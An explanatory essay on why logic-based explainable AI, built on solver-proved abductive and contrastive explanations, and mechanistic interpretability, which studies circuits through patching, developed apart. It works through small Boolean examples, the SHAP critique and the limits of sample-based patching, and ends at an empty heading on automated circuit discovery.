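# Why logic-based explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability developed apart

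## Two research programmes for explaining neural networks

Logic-based explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability are two research fields that try to explain what neural networks do. In logic-based explainable AI, researchers use automated reasoning software to prove which parts of an input guarantee a network's prediction. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a network's internal components and run experiments on them to find out which ones do the computing. Logic-based explainable AI took shape in 2018 and 2019, and mechanistic interpretability took shape from 2020 onwards. The two fields have seldom drawn on each other's work.

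### What a neural network computes

A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them and applies a simple non-linear rule to every sum. A common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a ReLU layer with inputs x and y forms the sums x − 2y + 1 and 3x + y. For x = 1 and y = 2 these are −2 and 5, so the layer outputs 0 and 5.

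The coefficients and constants in such sums are the network's weights. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples, and after that they stay fixed. The 0 and the 5 are activations, which vary with the input, and each unit that produces one is a neuron. Anyone with the file can read every weight and compute every activation. But there may be billions of these numbers, and because no engineer chose their values, they come with no explanation of what they are for.

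A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as reptile or mammal, or loan granted or loan refused. Researchers call its output a prediction even when it isn't about the future. An input feature is one variable of the input, such as a pixel in an image or the income column in a table. A learned feature is a property, such as the presence of a curved edge, that the network comes to represent in its internal activations during training.

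### Scoring the input features

By 2018 a popular way to explain a prediction was feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its importance. LIME, a program from 2016, generates many variations on the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a much simpler model to the results, usually a linear one whose coefficients serve as the scores. SHAP uses a scoring method from game theory that treats the input features as players in a team and credits each with its average contribution to the output. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that matter most in an image, typically using the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as a pixel changes).

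Anchors, from the same researchers as LIME, returns a rule instead of scores. The rule fixes a few input features at their current values, which makes the model very likely to give the same prediction whatever the other features are.

LIME, SHAP and Anchors are convenient because they never look inside a model and so work on nearly any of them. They also remain in use. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many variants of LIME, and *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) includes LIME as a state-of-the-art baseline in its experiments. In *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), even Marques-Silva, who is critical of these methods, ranks SHAP among the most successful approaches to explanation.

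### Proof in place of sampling

A LIME score depends on the variations that the program happened to try. Anchors have the same limitation. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, targets rules that hold about 95 per cent of the time and checks them on a separate test dataset. Such a rule can be useful, but the next input may be an exception. A guarantee is a statement proved for every case in a stated set, so it cannot fail within that set. Twenty yes-or-no input features already allow more than a million inputs, so trying them all soon becomes infeasible and proof needs other tools.

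A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. To prove a claim about a classifier, a researcher writes the classifier as a formula, adds the statement that the claim is false, and runs the solver. If nothing satisfies the combined formula, the claim holds. If something does, the solver returns it as a counterexample. Related solvers handle sums and inequalities over real numbers, which neural networks require. Running times can grow exponentially in the worst case, though Marques-Silva, who worked on SAT solvers in the 1990s, complains that people too readily assume the worst case is typical. Neural network verification uses similar tools to prove that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a region, for example that no slight change to an image's pixels alters its class.

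Knowledge compilation instead translates the formula once, perhaps with a great deal of computation, into a form that makes many later questions quick to answer. Shih, Choi and Darwiche applied this method to probabilistic models, not neural networks, in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (May 2018). They turned each classifier into a decision diagram, a branching chart that checks one input feature at a time, in a fixed order, and ends in yes or no. One of their classifiers guesses a US congressman's party from 16 votes, and its diagram covers all 65,536 possible voting records with 630 nodes.

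Shih and colleagues used such a diagram to compute "prime implicant explanations", minimal sets of input features that, once fixed, make all the others irrelevant to the decision. Their example is a toy model for university admissions whose inputs are work experience, first-time application, the entrance exam and school grades. An applicant with all four in her favour is admitted, and the decision has three explanations: work experience and grades; work experience, first-time status and the exam; and first-time status, the exam and grades.

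In November of that year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same kind of explanation through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would account for it. They skipped compilation and called a solver for each prediction. They also applied the method to very small neural networks, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Marques-Silva dates the start of the field to these two papers and treats their definitions as equivalent. This kind of explanation is now usually called an abductive explanation. It is a minimal set of input features that, when held at their values, guarantees the prediction.

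The same three researchers then used their solver to check explanations produced by heuristic methods. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) trained a small model of boosted decision trees, again not a neural network, to sort animals into classes. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But a toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver produced a longer explanation: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The model classifies every input with these six features as a reptile, including inputs that match no real animal. The explanation omits venom, although the model's score for "reptile" depends only on that feature. With the six features fixed, "reptile"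 still scores higher than every other class when the venom is removed, so the explanation doesn't need to include it.

They repeated the check on five datasets about people, on topics such as income, credit and reoffending. On the German credit data, 99.7 per cent of the explanations from Anchors and 85.3 per cent of those from LIME failed for at least one possible input. On a loan dataset, the figures were only 3 per cent for Anchors and 24 per cent for LIME.

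The test is strict because a single counterexample counts as a failure, however implausible the person it describes. A rule meant to hold in 95 per cent of cases can still do so despite one counterexample, and LIME's top-scoring input features were never claimed to be sufficient for the prediction. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) partly addressed this objection by including background knowledge in its experiments about how input features depend on one another, which excludes many impossible cases. LIME, SHAP and Anchors still produced some incorrect explanations on most of the datasets.

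### The Circuits thread

Mechanistic interpretability began among people with quite different habits. On 10 March 2020, the online journal Distill opened a series of short articles called the Circuits thread. In the first essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), all at OpenAI, proposed to study a neural network the way a biologist studies an organism. They chose InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. According to Distill's page for the thread, they planned to go through the model neuron by neuron and try to understand each one and its connections.

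The essay contains three claims. The first is that networks consist of meaningful learned features, each of which corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons, often just one). The second is that weights connect these learned features into neural circuits that a person can understand. The third is that similar learned features and neural circuits form in different models. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them with the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

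Their best evidence concerned curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. They generated images that made such a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated photographs that activated the neuron, its activation fell while that of the detector for the next angle rose. Finally, they built an artificial version, setting its weights by hand according to their account of how curve detection works, and it behaved much like the original. Researchers have since added other experiments, especially patching, in which they replace the activations of chosen components and observe how the output changes.

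Olah and colleagues admitted that their arguments did not fully rule out some rare second kind of image that also activates the neurons. They judged the evidence good enough by the standards of neuroscience, but anyone trained on SAT solvers would care most about that rare case.

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" came out of the same project. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, credits it to Chris Olah and places its first public use in the Circuits thread. The thread's opening essay doesn't use the exact phrase, but its author contributions note mentions the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". The first explicit definition followed in 2021, after several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic and switched from image models to language models. It compared the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled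 program.

In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah explained that he wanted the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from other research of around 2018, "notably saliency maps". Shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to reconsider. The field's name thus reflects an opposition to feature attribution that has since eased, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers have returned to gradient-based attribution.

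### "Feature" and "circuit"

Both fields use the words "feature" and "circuit", but with different meanings. In logic-based explainable AI, a feature is an input feature, like the exam result in the admissions model. This is the older usage in machine learning, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. In mechanistic interpretability, the word nearly always means a learned feature, which researchers have had trouble defining. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, calls a satisfying definition "surprisingly hard". Defining a learned feature as a property that people can name excludes any property they have no concept for, while allowing any function of the input makes "car or cat" as good a learned feature as "car".

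"Circuit" is more confusing, because its two meanings are close. To a logician it suggests a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) recounts that electrical engineers used prime implicants to make circuits smaller. A neural circuit is a subset of a trained network's components said to produce a given behaviour, and its connections carry real-valued weights. Yet Olah and colleagues report neural circuits that implement AND, OR or XOR over learned features. These compute roughly what small Boolean circuits would, but researchers had to discover that by experiment.

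### A shared complaint

The two fields objected to feature attribution for different reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues wrote in 2018 that neither LIME nor saliency maps offered any guarantee of quality, and Marques-Silva has since argued that methods without rigour can mislead people who rely on them in high-risk settings. Olah worried that a score for each pixel does not explain the algorithm in the weights.

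Both groups, though, criticise these methods for being local. Ignatiev and colleagues observed in 2019 that LIME and Anchors explore only the surroundings of one input, so their explanations may fail further away. Olah says much the same of saliency maps. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input features, and a saliency map avoids this problem by describing only the neighbourhood of one input. Both groups' remedies use the network's weights instead of treating it as a black box. Olah proposes reading the weights because, like a program's code, they are a finite description of everything the network does. The formal researchers quantify over the whole input space, and they need the weights because they must write the network out as constraints before a solver can prove anything about it.

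In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that for small enough neural circuits, statements about behaviour "become questions of mathematical reasoning". This was something of an invitation to researchers in logic-based explainable AI, where Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had first used a solver on mathematical questions about small networks more than a year earlier. Why did the two fields make so little use of each other, when both studied neural networks and had a common rival?

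## How logic-based explanation works and what it proves

The two fields developed apart partly because they accept different things as explanations. Researchers in logic-based explainable AI start with a definition of an explanation that a set of input features either meets or doesn't. They then need a method for finding sets that meet it, and a model for which the search finishes.

### Two definitions

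Take a classifier M and an input v with values v1, v2 and so on, which M assigns to class c. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, builds the definition of an abductive explanation on the following condition. A set S of input features is sufficient if

for every input x: if xi = vi for all i in S, then M(x) = c.

This means that every input that agrees with v on S gets the same prediction as v, whatever values its other input features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any member is removed. Every prediction has at least one, because the set of all input features is sufficient (only v agrees with v everywhere) and one can remove members until removing any other would make the set insufficient.

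Contrastive explanations concern what would have to change for M to give a different answer. A set Y of input features can change the prediction if

there is an input x such that xi = vi for all i outside Y, and M(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of input features such that changing their values, while keeping all other features fixed, can make M predict another class. A refused loan applicant might find this more useful than an abductive explanation, because it lists features that could have changed the decision if their values had been different.

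For example, the function f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), whose inputs are 0 or 1, outputs 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). Holding x1 at 1 guarantees that output, so {1} is an abductive explanation. Holding both x2 and x3 at 1 also guarantees it, but holding only one of them does not, so {2, 3} is another. The output changes to 0 only if x1 and at least one of x2 and x3 change to 0, so the contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

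An explanation is minimal if none of its members can be removed, so {2, 3} counts even though {1} is smaller. Both definitions refer only to inputs and outputs. The formula (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3) uses different gates but computes the same function as f, so it has the same explanations.

### The deletion algorithm

*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) describes a simple way to find one abductive explanation. The method starts with every input feature fixed at its value in v. It then takes the features one at a time, in any order, and checks whether the others that are still fixed would guarantee the prediction without that feature. If they would, the method frees the feature permanently; otherwise, the feature stays fixed. The features still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation.

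The table runs the algorithm on f at (1, 1, 1) in two orders.

| Order | Try to free | Still fixed | Can f become 0? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | x2, x3 | no | free x1 |
| | x2 | x3 | yes, at (0, 0, 1) | keep x2 |
| | x3 | x2 | yes, at (0, 1, 0) | keep x3 |
| x3, x2, x1 | x3 | x1, x2 | no | free x3 |
| | x2 | x1 | no | free x2 |
| | x1 | none | yes, at (0, 0, 0) | keep x1 |

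The first order returns {2, 3} and the second returns {1}. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with x1 return {2, 3} and the other four return {1}.

One pass is enough because a sufficient set stays sufficient when more input features are added. In the first run, x2 had to stay fixed when x3 was the only other fixed input feature, and fixing fewer features later could not have made x2 unnecessary. The algorithm never has to revisit a decision, so it needs n tests for a model with n input features.

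The order in which features are freed matters more on images. In 2018 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart and freed the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The resulting explanations consisted of the bottom part of the image. The researchers conceded that this is "perfectly correct from the logical perspective" but gives a user little idea of why the image counts as a 1 or a 3. Freeing the outermost pixels first, or the dark ones, gave different explanations of the same images. The solver had proved all of these explanations, so the choice between them depended on a person's preference about which pixels should matter.

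### Hitting sets

Each kind of explanation determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. The abductive explanations of f are {1} and {2, 3}, so a set that hits both must contain 1 and either 2 or 3. The minimal ones are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are the contrastive explanations. In the other direction, the minimal sets that hit both {1, 2} and {1, 3} are {1} and {2, 3}, which are the abductive explanations.

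Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this holds for every classifier they could express in logic. Suppose an abductive explanation S and a contrastive explanation Y had no feature in common. Fixing S would then leave all of Y free, and some change to Y alters the prediction, so S would not guarantee the prediction. Every S must therefore hit every Y, meaning that they share at least one feature. Conversely, suppose a set hits every contrastive explanation but is not sufficient. Some input then agrees with v on that set but gets a different prediction. The features where that input differs from v must include a contrastive explanation, and the set does not hit it, which contradicts the assumption. So the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

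Their own proof uses a theorem that Reiter published in 1987 about diagnosing faulty devices. The theorem relates two kinds of sets. One contains components that cannot all be working, and the other contains components whose failure would explain what the engineer observed. The field therefore inherited many algorithms from research on diagnosis and on inconsistent formulas.

With these algorithms, Ignatiev, Narodytska and their co-authors could use a solver to list every explanation of a prediction, whereas one run of the deletion algorithm returns only one. They did this for boosted decision trees on six datasets. On the lending data, a decision had on average 1.8 abductive and 2.0 contrastive explanations. On the German credit data, the averages were 59.2 and 66.8, so an applicant given a single explanation sees one of dozens. Listing them all took about 17 seconds per applicant. *On the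 Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all the contrastive explanations of a decision tree's prediction in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The same does not hold for abductive explanations.

The duality also implies that an input feature appears in every abductive explanation exactly when it forms a contrastive explanation on its own. Ignatiev and colleagues used this to examine a model that separates real handwritten digits from fakes produced by another network. For one real 6, many of the single-pixel contrastive explanations were at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to rely on this defect.

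### The solver route

Each step of the deletion algorithm checks whether some input agrees with v on a given set of features but gets a different prediction. One way to do this check is to write the model as constraints and run a solver. A model made of rules translates directly into logic. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) uses such a translation for decision lists, which are chains of if-else rules. Encoding a neural network also requires arithmetic, so in 2018 Ignatiev and colleagues tried two types of solver other than SAT solvers. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines SAT-solving methods with procedures for numbers. A mixed integer linear programming (MILP) solver handles linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

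ReLU is nonlinear, but each of its two cases is linear, so the encoding adds a variable z, either 0 or 1, to select between them. It writes a neuron's weighted sum as t − s, where neither t nor s may be negative. When z is 1, t must be 0, and when z is 0, s must be 0. Then t equals the sum when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, which is what ReLU outputs.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate this with a network of one neuron that computes x1 OR x2. A single neuron can also compute f. Its sum is 2x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5, which is positive exactly when f is 1, so the constraint is

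2x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5 = t − s,

and the network predicts 1 when t is above 0. To test whether {2, 3} is sufficient, set x2 and x3 to 1 and demand the opposite prediction, t = 0. The constraint shrinks to 2x1 + 0.5 = −s. The left side is at least 0.5 and the right side is never positive, so there is no solution, and that is the proof. To test {3}, set only x3 to 1. Now 2x1 + x2 − 0.5 = −s has a solution with x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and s = 0.5. The solver returns the input (0, 0, 1), which is the counterexample in the table.

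A larger network needs one such group of constraints for each neuron. On tabular datasets with 9 to 32 input features, the MILP solver took less than a second on average to find a minimal explanation. Depending on the dataset, the explanations contained between 28.5 and 86.7 per cent of the input features on average, and for some inputs no feature could be removed. On the digit images, which have 784 pixels, the MILP solver took about 53 seconds per explanation, while the SMT solvers produced none within an hour.

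Finding the smallest explanation requires a different algorithm, which uses hitting sets. Suppose the algorithm starts with the empty set for f, and the solver returns (0, 0, 0). The explanation must then contain at least one of x1, x2 and x3, because the output changed when none of them was fixed. The algorithm next tries {3}. The solver returns (0, 0, 1), so the explanation must contain x1 or x2. The algorithm then tries {2}, which meets both conditions. The solver returns (0, 1, 0), so the explanation must also contain x1 or x3. {1} is now the only single-member set that meets all three conditions, and the solver confirms that it is sufficient. Each candidate is the smallest set that fits what the solver has found so far, so the first one to pass is a smallest explanation.

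The gain was modest. On the congressional voting records, the average explanation shrank from 4.56 votes to 3.46. On three other datasets, the search did not finish all the samples within half an hour, and on the digit images it never finished at all.

### The compilation route

Shih and colleagues do the hard computation once, in advance, by building a decision diagram of the function. For a function like f, the diagram needs only three nodes. It checks x1 first and ends in "yes" if x1 is 1. Otherwise it checks x2 and ends in "no" if x2 is 0. If x2 is 1, it checks x3 and ends in "yes" only if x3 is 1. To test whether {2, 3} is sufficient, we follow both branches at x1 but only the 1-branches at x2 and x3. Every path ends in "yes", so the set is sufficient. The test takes one pass through the diagram and requires no search.

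One recursive calculation on the diagram also finds every abductive explanation. It starts at the top, with x1. Explanations that leave x1 out must work whether x1 is 0 or 1. When x1 is 0 the function is x2 AND x3, and when x1 is 1 it is always true, so the only explanation that works for both is {2, 3}. Explanations that include x1 need to work only when x1 is 1, so x1 alone is enough, which gives {1}. In larger diagrams, the calculation repeats this step at every node.

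For one Republican congressman with a full record of 16 votes, this method found 30 explanations of the classifier's decision, the shortest of which fix nine votes. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained four neural networks on the dataset and got explanations of three to five votes for the same man. They suggested that neural networks might generalise better than the probabilistic classifier. But a three-vote explanation means that the network predicts "Republican" for all 8,192 ways of casting the other 13 votes, which isn't obviously a virtue. The comparison does show that these explanations are about the model, since the same record gets a different explanation from each classifier.

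Compiling a model also makes it possible to answer questions that a yes-or-no solver cannot easily handle, especially how many inputs have some property. For example, the function f outputs 1 on five of its eight inputs, and the voting diagram classifies 32,256 of the 65,536 possible records as Republican. However, compilation can produce a diagram too large to store.

### Networks compiled neuron by neuron

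Around 2019 and 2020, Darwiche's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied this approach to neural networks, despite their real-valued weights, by restricting the inputs and the neurons. Every input had to be 0 or 1, and every neuron output 1 if its sum reached a threshold and 0 if it did not. Each neuron then computes a Boolean function, whatever its weights. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. This is equivalent to a rule without decimals, in which the neuron outputs 1 if A or B is 1 when C is 0, but only if both are 1 when C is 1.

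They first compile each neuron into a decision diagram, then join the diagrams the way the network joins its neurons, which gives one Boolean circuit for the whole network. The circuit is correct but hard to query, so they compile it again, gate by gate, into a sentential decision diagram. This is a more compact relative of the ordinary decision diagram and supports the same quick tests and counts.

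The group's preliminary work in 2019 could compile neurons with dozens of inputs. The 2020 paper added a method for neurons with hundreds, which requires whole-number weights. The method adds up a neuron's inputs one by one. Two partial inputs that reach the same running total can share a node, because the remaining inputs affect them equally. Real-valued weights have to be rounded first. For single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell 0 from 1, rounding to two digits still gave 98.6 per cent accuracy, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

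The main case study used the older, exact method of compiling neurons on a small network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s with 98.74 per cent accuracy. The images were 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white. The network had 59 neurons, with a first layer of 7 by 7, a second layer of 3 by 3 and a single output neuron, and it compiled to a diagram of 5,900 nodes. For comparison, InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons.

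The diagram showed that the shortest explanation for one image of a 0 consisted of three white pixels. If those three are white, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels look like. Shi and colleagues drew a 1 around them, and the network classified it as a 0. They concluded that the network had not learned the conceptual difference between the digits and relied on whichever pixels best separated the training images.

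They then compared two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2. The accuracies were close, at 98.18 and 96.93 per cent. But averaged over all 2^256 possible images, flipping the first network's answer took 11.77 pixel changes, and flipping the second's took only 3.62. Nearly all of those images are noise, so the test images are a fairer basis for comparison. On those, the averages were closer, at 4.47 for the first network and 2.61 for the second.

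The compiled form also showed that a block of pixels near the middle of the image had no effect on the 0-versus-1 network's output. These pixels fed into only one unit of the second layer, and the Boolean function of the output neuron did not depend on that unit. This proved that the unit does nothing, the sort of fact that researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually look for by experiment. Later research on compiling such neurons, including *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023), has aimed to verify binary networks.

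### A SHAP score of zero for the only input feature that matters

Logic-based explanation is worth this effort only if the popular methods go wrong in ways that matter. In his 2024 survey, Marques-Silva gives an example that uses a regression tree (a decision tree that outputs a number) instead of a neural network. Its inputs are x1 and x2, which can be 0 or 1, and x3, which can be 0, 1 or 2. If x1 is 1, the tree outputs 0.5. If x1 is 0, it outputs 0 unless x3 is 1, in which case it outputs 4.5 or 2.25 depending on x2.

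At the input (1, 1, 2) the output is 0.5, and x1 alone guarantees it. {1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one. Marques-Silva calls an input feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, so x1 is relevant and the other two are irrelevant. Yet the SHAP score of x1 is 0, while x2 scores −0.0625 and x3 scores −0.25.

The calculation shows how this comes about. SHAP reveals the input features one at a time, records how much each one moves the average output, and averages over all the orders. With nothing revealed, the average output of the tree is 0.8125. Revealing x1 always brings it to 0.5, but the starting point varies:

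- If x1 comes first, the average falls from 0.8125, a change of −0.3125. This happens in a third of the orders.
- If only x2 came before, it falls from 0.625, a change of −0.125, in a sixth of the orders.
- If only x3 came before, it rises from 0.25, a change of +0.25, in a sixth of the orders.
- If x1 comes last, it again rises from 0.25, in a third of the orders.

The weighted changes cancel exactly. Better sampling would not help, since these are the true SHAP scores and not estimates.

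The SHAP scores do satisfy their definition. They add up to −0.3125, the difference between this output and the average one. The scores of x2 and x3 are negative because their values make high outputs less likely on the x1 = 0 side of the tree, even though this input lies on the other side. Many users mistakenly read the scores as a ranking of what decided the prediction. But the tree is tiny, and its outputs appear chosen to make the terms cancel, so it can't show how often the problem arises in practice.

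SHAP scores do carry information about what can change a prediction. In the experiment on real and fake digits, Ignatiev and colleagues took the pixels that appear in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations of an image and compared them with an equal number of SHAP's top pixels. About 40 per cent matched, where chance would give around 8 per cent. But SHAP scores come with no guarantee for any particular case, and several researchers have since proposed importance scores computed from abductive explanations instead.

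### Explanations too long to read

In the 2018 experiments, an explanation of a digit image contained on average 64 per cent of the pixels, or about 500. Few people would find an explanation that large helpful. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept this objection and cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven", the rough limit on how many items a person can keep in mind.

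The field's main response is to weaken the guarantee. A probabilistic explanation is a set of input features that, when held at their values, keep the prediction the same with at least a chosen probability. For f at (1, 1, 1), if all inputs are equally likely, holding only x2 at 1 gives the output 1 in three cases out of four, so {2} can replace {2, 3} at a threshold of 75 per cent. These explanations resemble the rules that Anchors produces, except that researchers compute the probability from the model, for a stated distribution of inputs, instead of estimating it from samples.

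But the relaxation breaks the property that made the deletion algorithm work. At the input (0, 1, 1), f also outputs 1. With nothing fixed, f outputs 1 on five of the eight possible inputs, but with x1 fixed at 0, it does so on only one of four. Fixing x1 has made the prediction less certain, so testing one removal at a time no longer establishes that a set is minimal. Researchers have found efficient methods for some models, including decision trees, by using a looser definition of minimality. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede that the resulting guarantees are weak.

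Another proposal keeps the full guarantee and makes each explanation cover more inputs. For the regression tree at (0, 1, 0), the ordinary explanation is that x1 = 0 and x3 = 0 guarantee an output of 0. An "inflated" explanation uses the same input features but allows x3 to be 0 or 2.

### Inputs that never occur

A sufficient explanation must hold for every input it covers, and most of those inputs may be unrealistic. The three white pixels guarantee a 0 across 2^253 images, hardly any of which look like handwriting. This requirement often makes explanations longer, because they have to include extra input features just to exclude cases that could never happen.

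*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* offers one remedy, which is to add background knowledge as constraints and require the guarantee only for inputs that satisfy them. Suppose that x2 and x3 in the example always have the same value, as "owns a car" and "pays car tax" might. Fixing either one at 1 also fixes the other, so {2} and {3} are each sufficient, and the abductive explanations become {1}, {2} and {3}. The only contrastive explanation is {1, 2, 3}, and the hitting-set relation still holds.

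However, somebody has to supply the constraints. For tabular data, they may come from an expert, or software may infer them from examples, a solution Marques-Silva mentions in his survey. If software infers a rule from a few thousand records and the next applicant breaks it, the guarantee doesn't cover her. Constraints for images are even harder to supply, because nobody has a formula for what a handwritten digit can look like. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) uses a cruder restriction, counting only inputs within a fixed distance of the one being explained.

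## How mechanistic interpretability works and how its findings are tested

A single neuron can compute f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), but so can a network with a hidden unit h between the inputs and the output y:

h = 1 if x2 + x3 ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise

y = 1 if x1 + h ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

The two networks give the same output for all eight inputs, so they have the same abductive and contrastive explanations. But only the second has a component that computes x2 AND x3. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for facts like this, now mostly in language models.

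A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Most studies examine two types of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head copies information from one token's position to another's. An MLP is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately.

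### From a behaviour to a neural circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that several research groups had followed. A researcher first chooses a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a number that measures it. One group studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model continues with 18 or a higher number. The group measured this as the total probability of endings above 17 minus the total probability of the other endings.

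The researcher then decides what to count as a component, such as an attention head, a single neuron or a learned feature. She may count the same head at two token positions as two components. She represents the network as a graph, with the components as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

In the next step, called patching, the researcher replaces the activation of one component, runs the model again and checks the measure. If the measure hardly changes, she leaves the component out. Otherwise she keeps it. She usually works backwards from the output, and the components she has kept at the end form the neural circuit.

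The researcher still has to say what each part of the network computes, and that description is only a hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by about thirty researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list ways to test such hypotheses. For instance, a good description should predict unusual failures or let someone build a working substitute for the part by hand, as researchers did for curve detectors in the Circuits thread. The review adds that people in the field have too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

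### Zero, mean and resampled patching

The outcome of a patch depends on the replacement value. Zero patching, or zero ablation, sets the activation to 0. This is simple, but later components may never receive a 0 there in normal operation, and the model can behave erratically. Mean patching uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant. Resampled patching, also called an interchange intervention, uses the component's activation on another input. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because more projects have used it. They also cite Chan and colleagues' argument that zeros and averages take a network too far from the activations it could really have.

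In the small network, h and the output are both 1 on the input (0, 1, 1). The table shows what happens when we replace h.

| Replacement for h | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over all eight inputs | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean over inputs with x2 = x3 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value from (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In the two rows where the output stays at 1, the replacement happened to carry the same information as the original. Someone who looked only at those rows could wrongly conclude that h has no effect on the output.

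Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same effect in a tiny language-model-style network that other researchers had compiled from a known program. The network computes what share of the symbols so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the symbols, which are the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves the connection's value unchanged, and the connection looks unnecessary. Zeroing removes the position information, so the connection looks essential. Both results are correct, because the two methods test different things. If working out positions is part of the task, the connection belongs in the neural circuit. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms on this network by patching in values from other inputs, but they scored the results against the circuit that is correct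 for zeroing, so the algorithms seemed to fail. When scored against the circuit that is correct for resampling, all three got perfect scores.

A researcher can also patch specific connections between components. Replacing a head's output affects everything downstream of it, whereas edge patching changes only what one later component receives. Path patching isolates the effect that passes through a chosen sequence of connections.

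### What a sample of inputs can support

On (0, 1, 1), setting h to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. On (1, 1, 1), the same patch changes nothing, because x1 = 1 is enough to make the output 1. If every input in a researcher's sample has x1 = 1, no patch that gives h one of its normal values will change the output, and she will conclude that h has no effect on it.

She is right about her own inputs. If she has tried all four inputs with x1 = 1, she has proved that h makes no difference among them. But she would be wrong to extend this conclusion to the whole network. This mistake is easy to make with a language model because researchers deliberately choose similar prompts, and whatever the prompts have in common may hide a component's role.

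A positive result, such as the flip at (0, 1, 1), proves that h matters for at least one input, whatever later tests find. The claim that h never matters covers every input, so testing only a sample of them can refute it but can't prove it.

Testing a patch on random inputs can support a claim about most inputs from the same source, but not all. If the patch leaves the output unchanged on 300 inputs drawn at random, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that it would change the output for fewer than 1 per cent of inputs from that source. The test does not show which inputs those would be, or how the patch would affect inputs from other sources. A small sample can also miss an effect. Zeroing h changes the output for one of the eight inputs, and ten random draws would miss that input about a quarter of the time. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, could prove that a unit of their digit classifier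 had no effect, because their compiled diagram covered all 2^256 possible images.

### Automated circuit discovery

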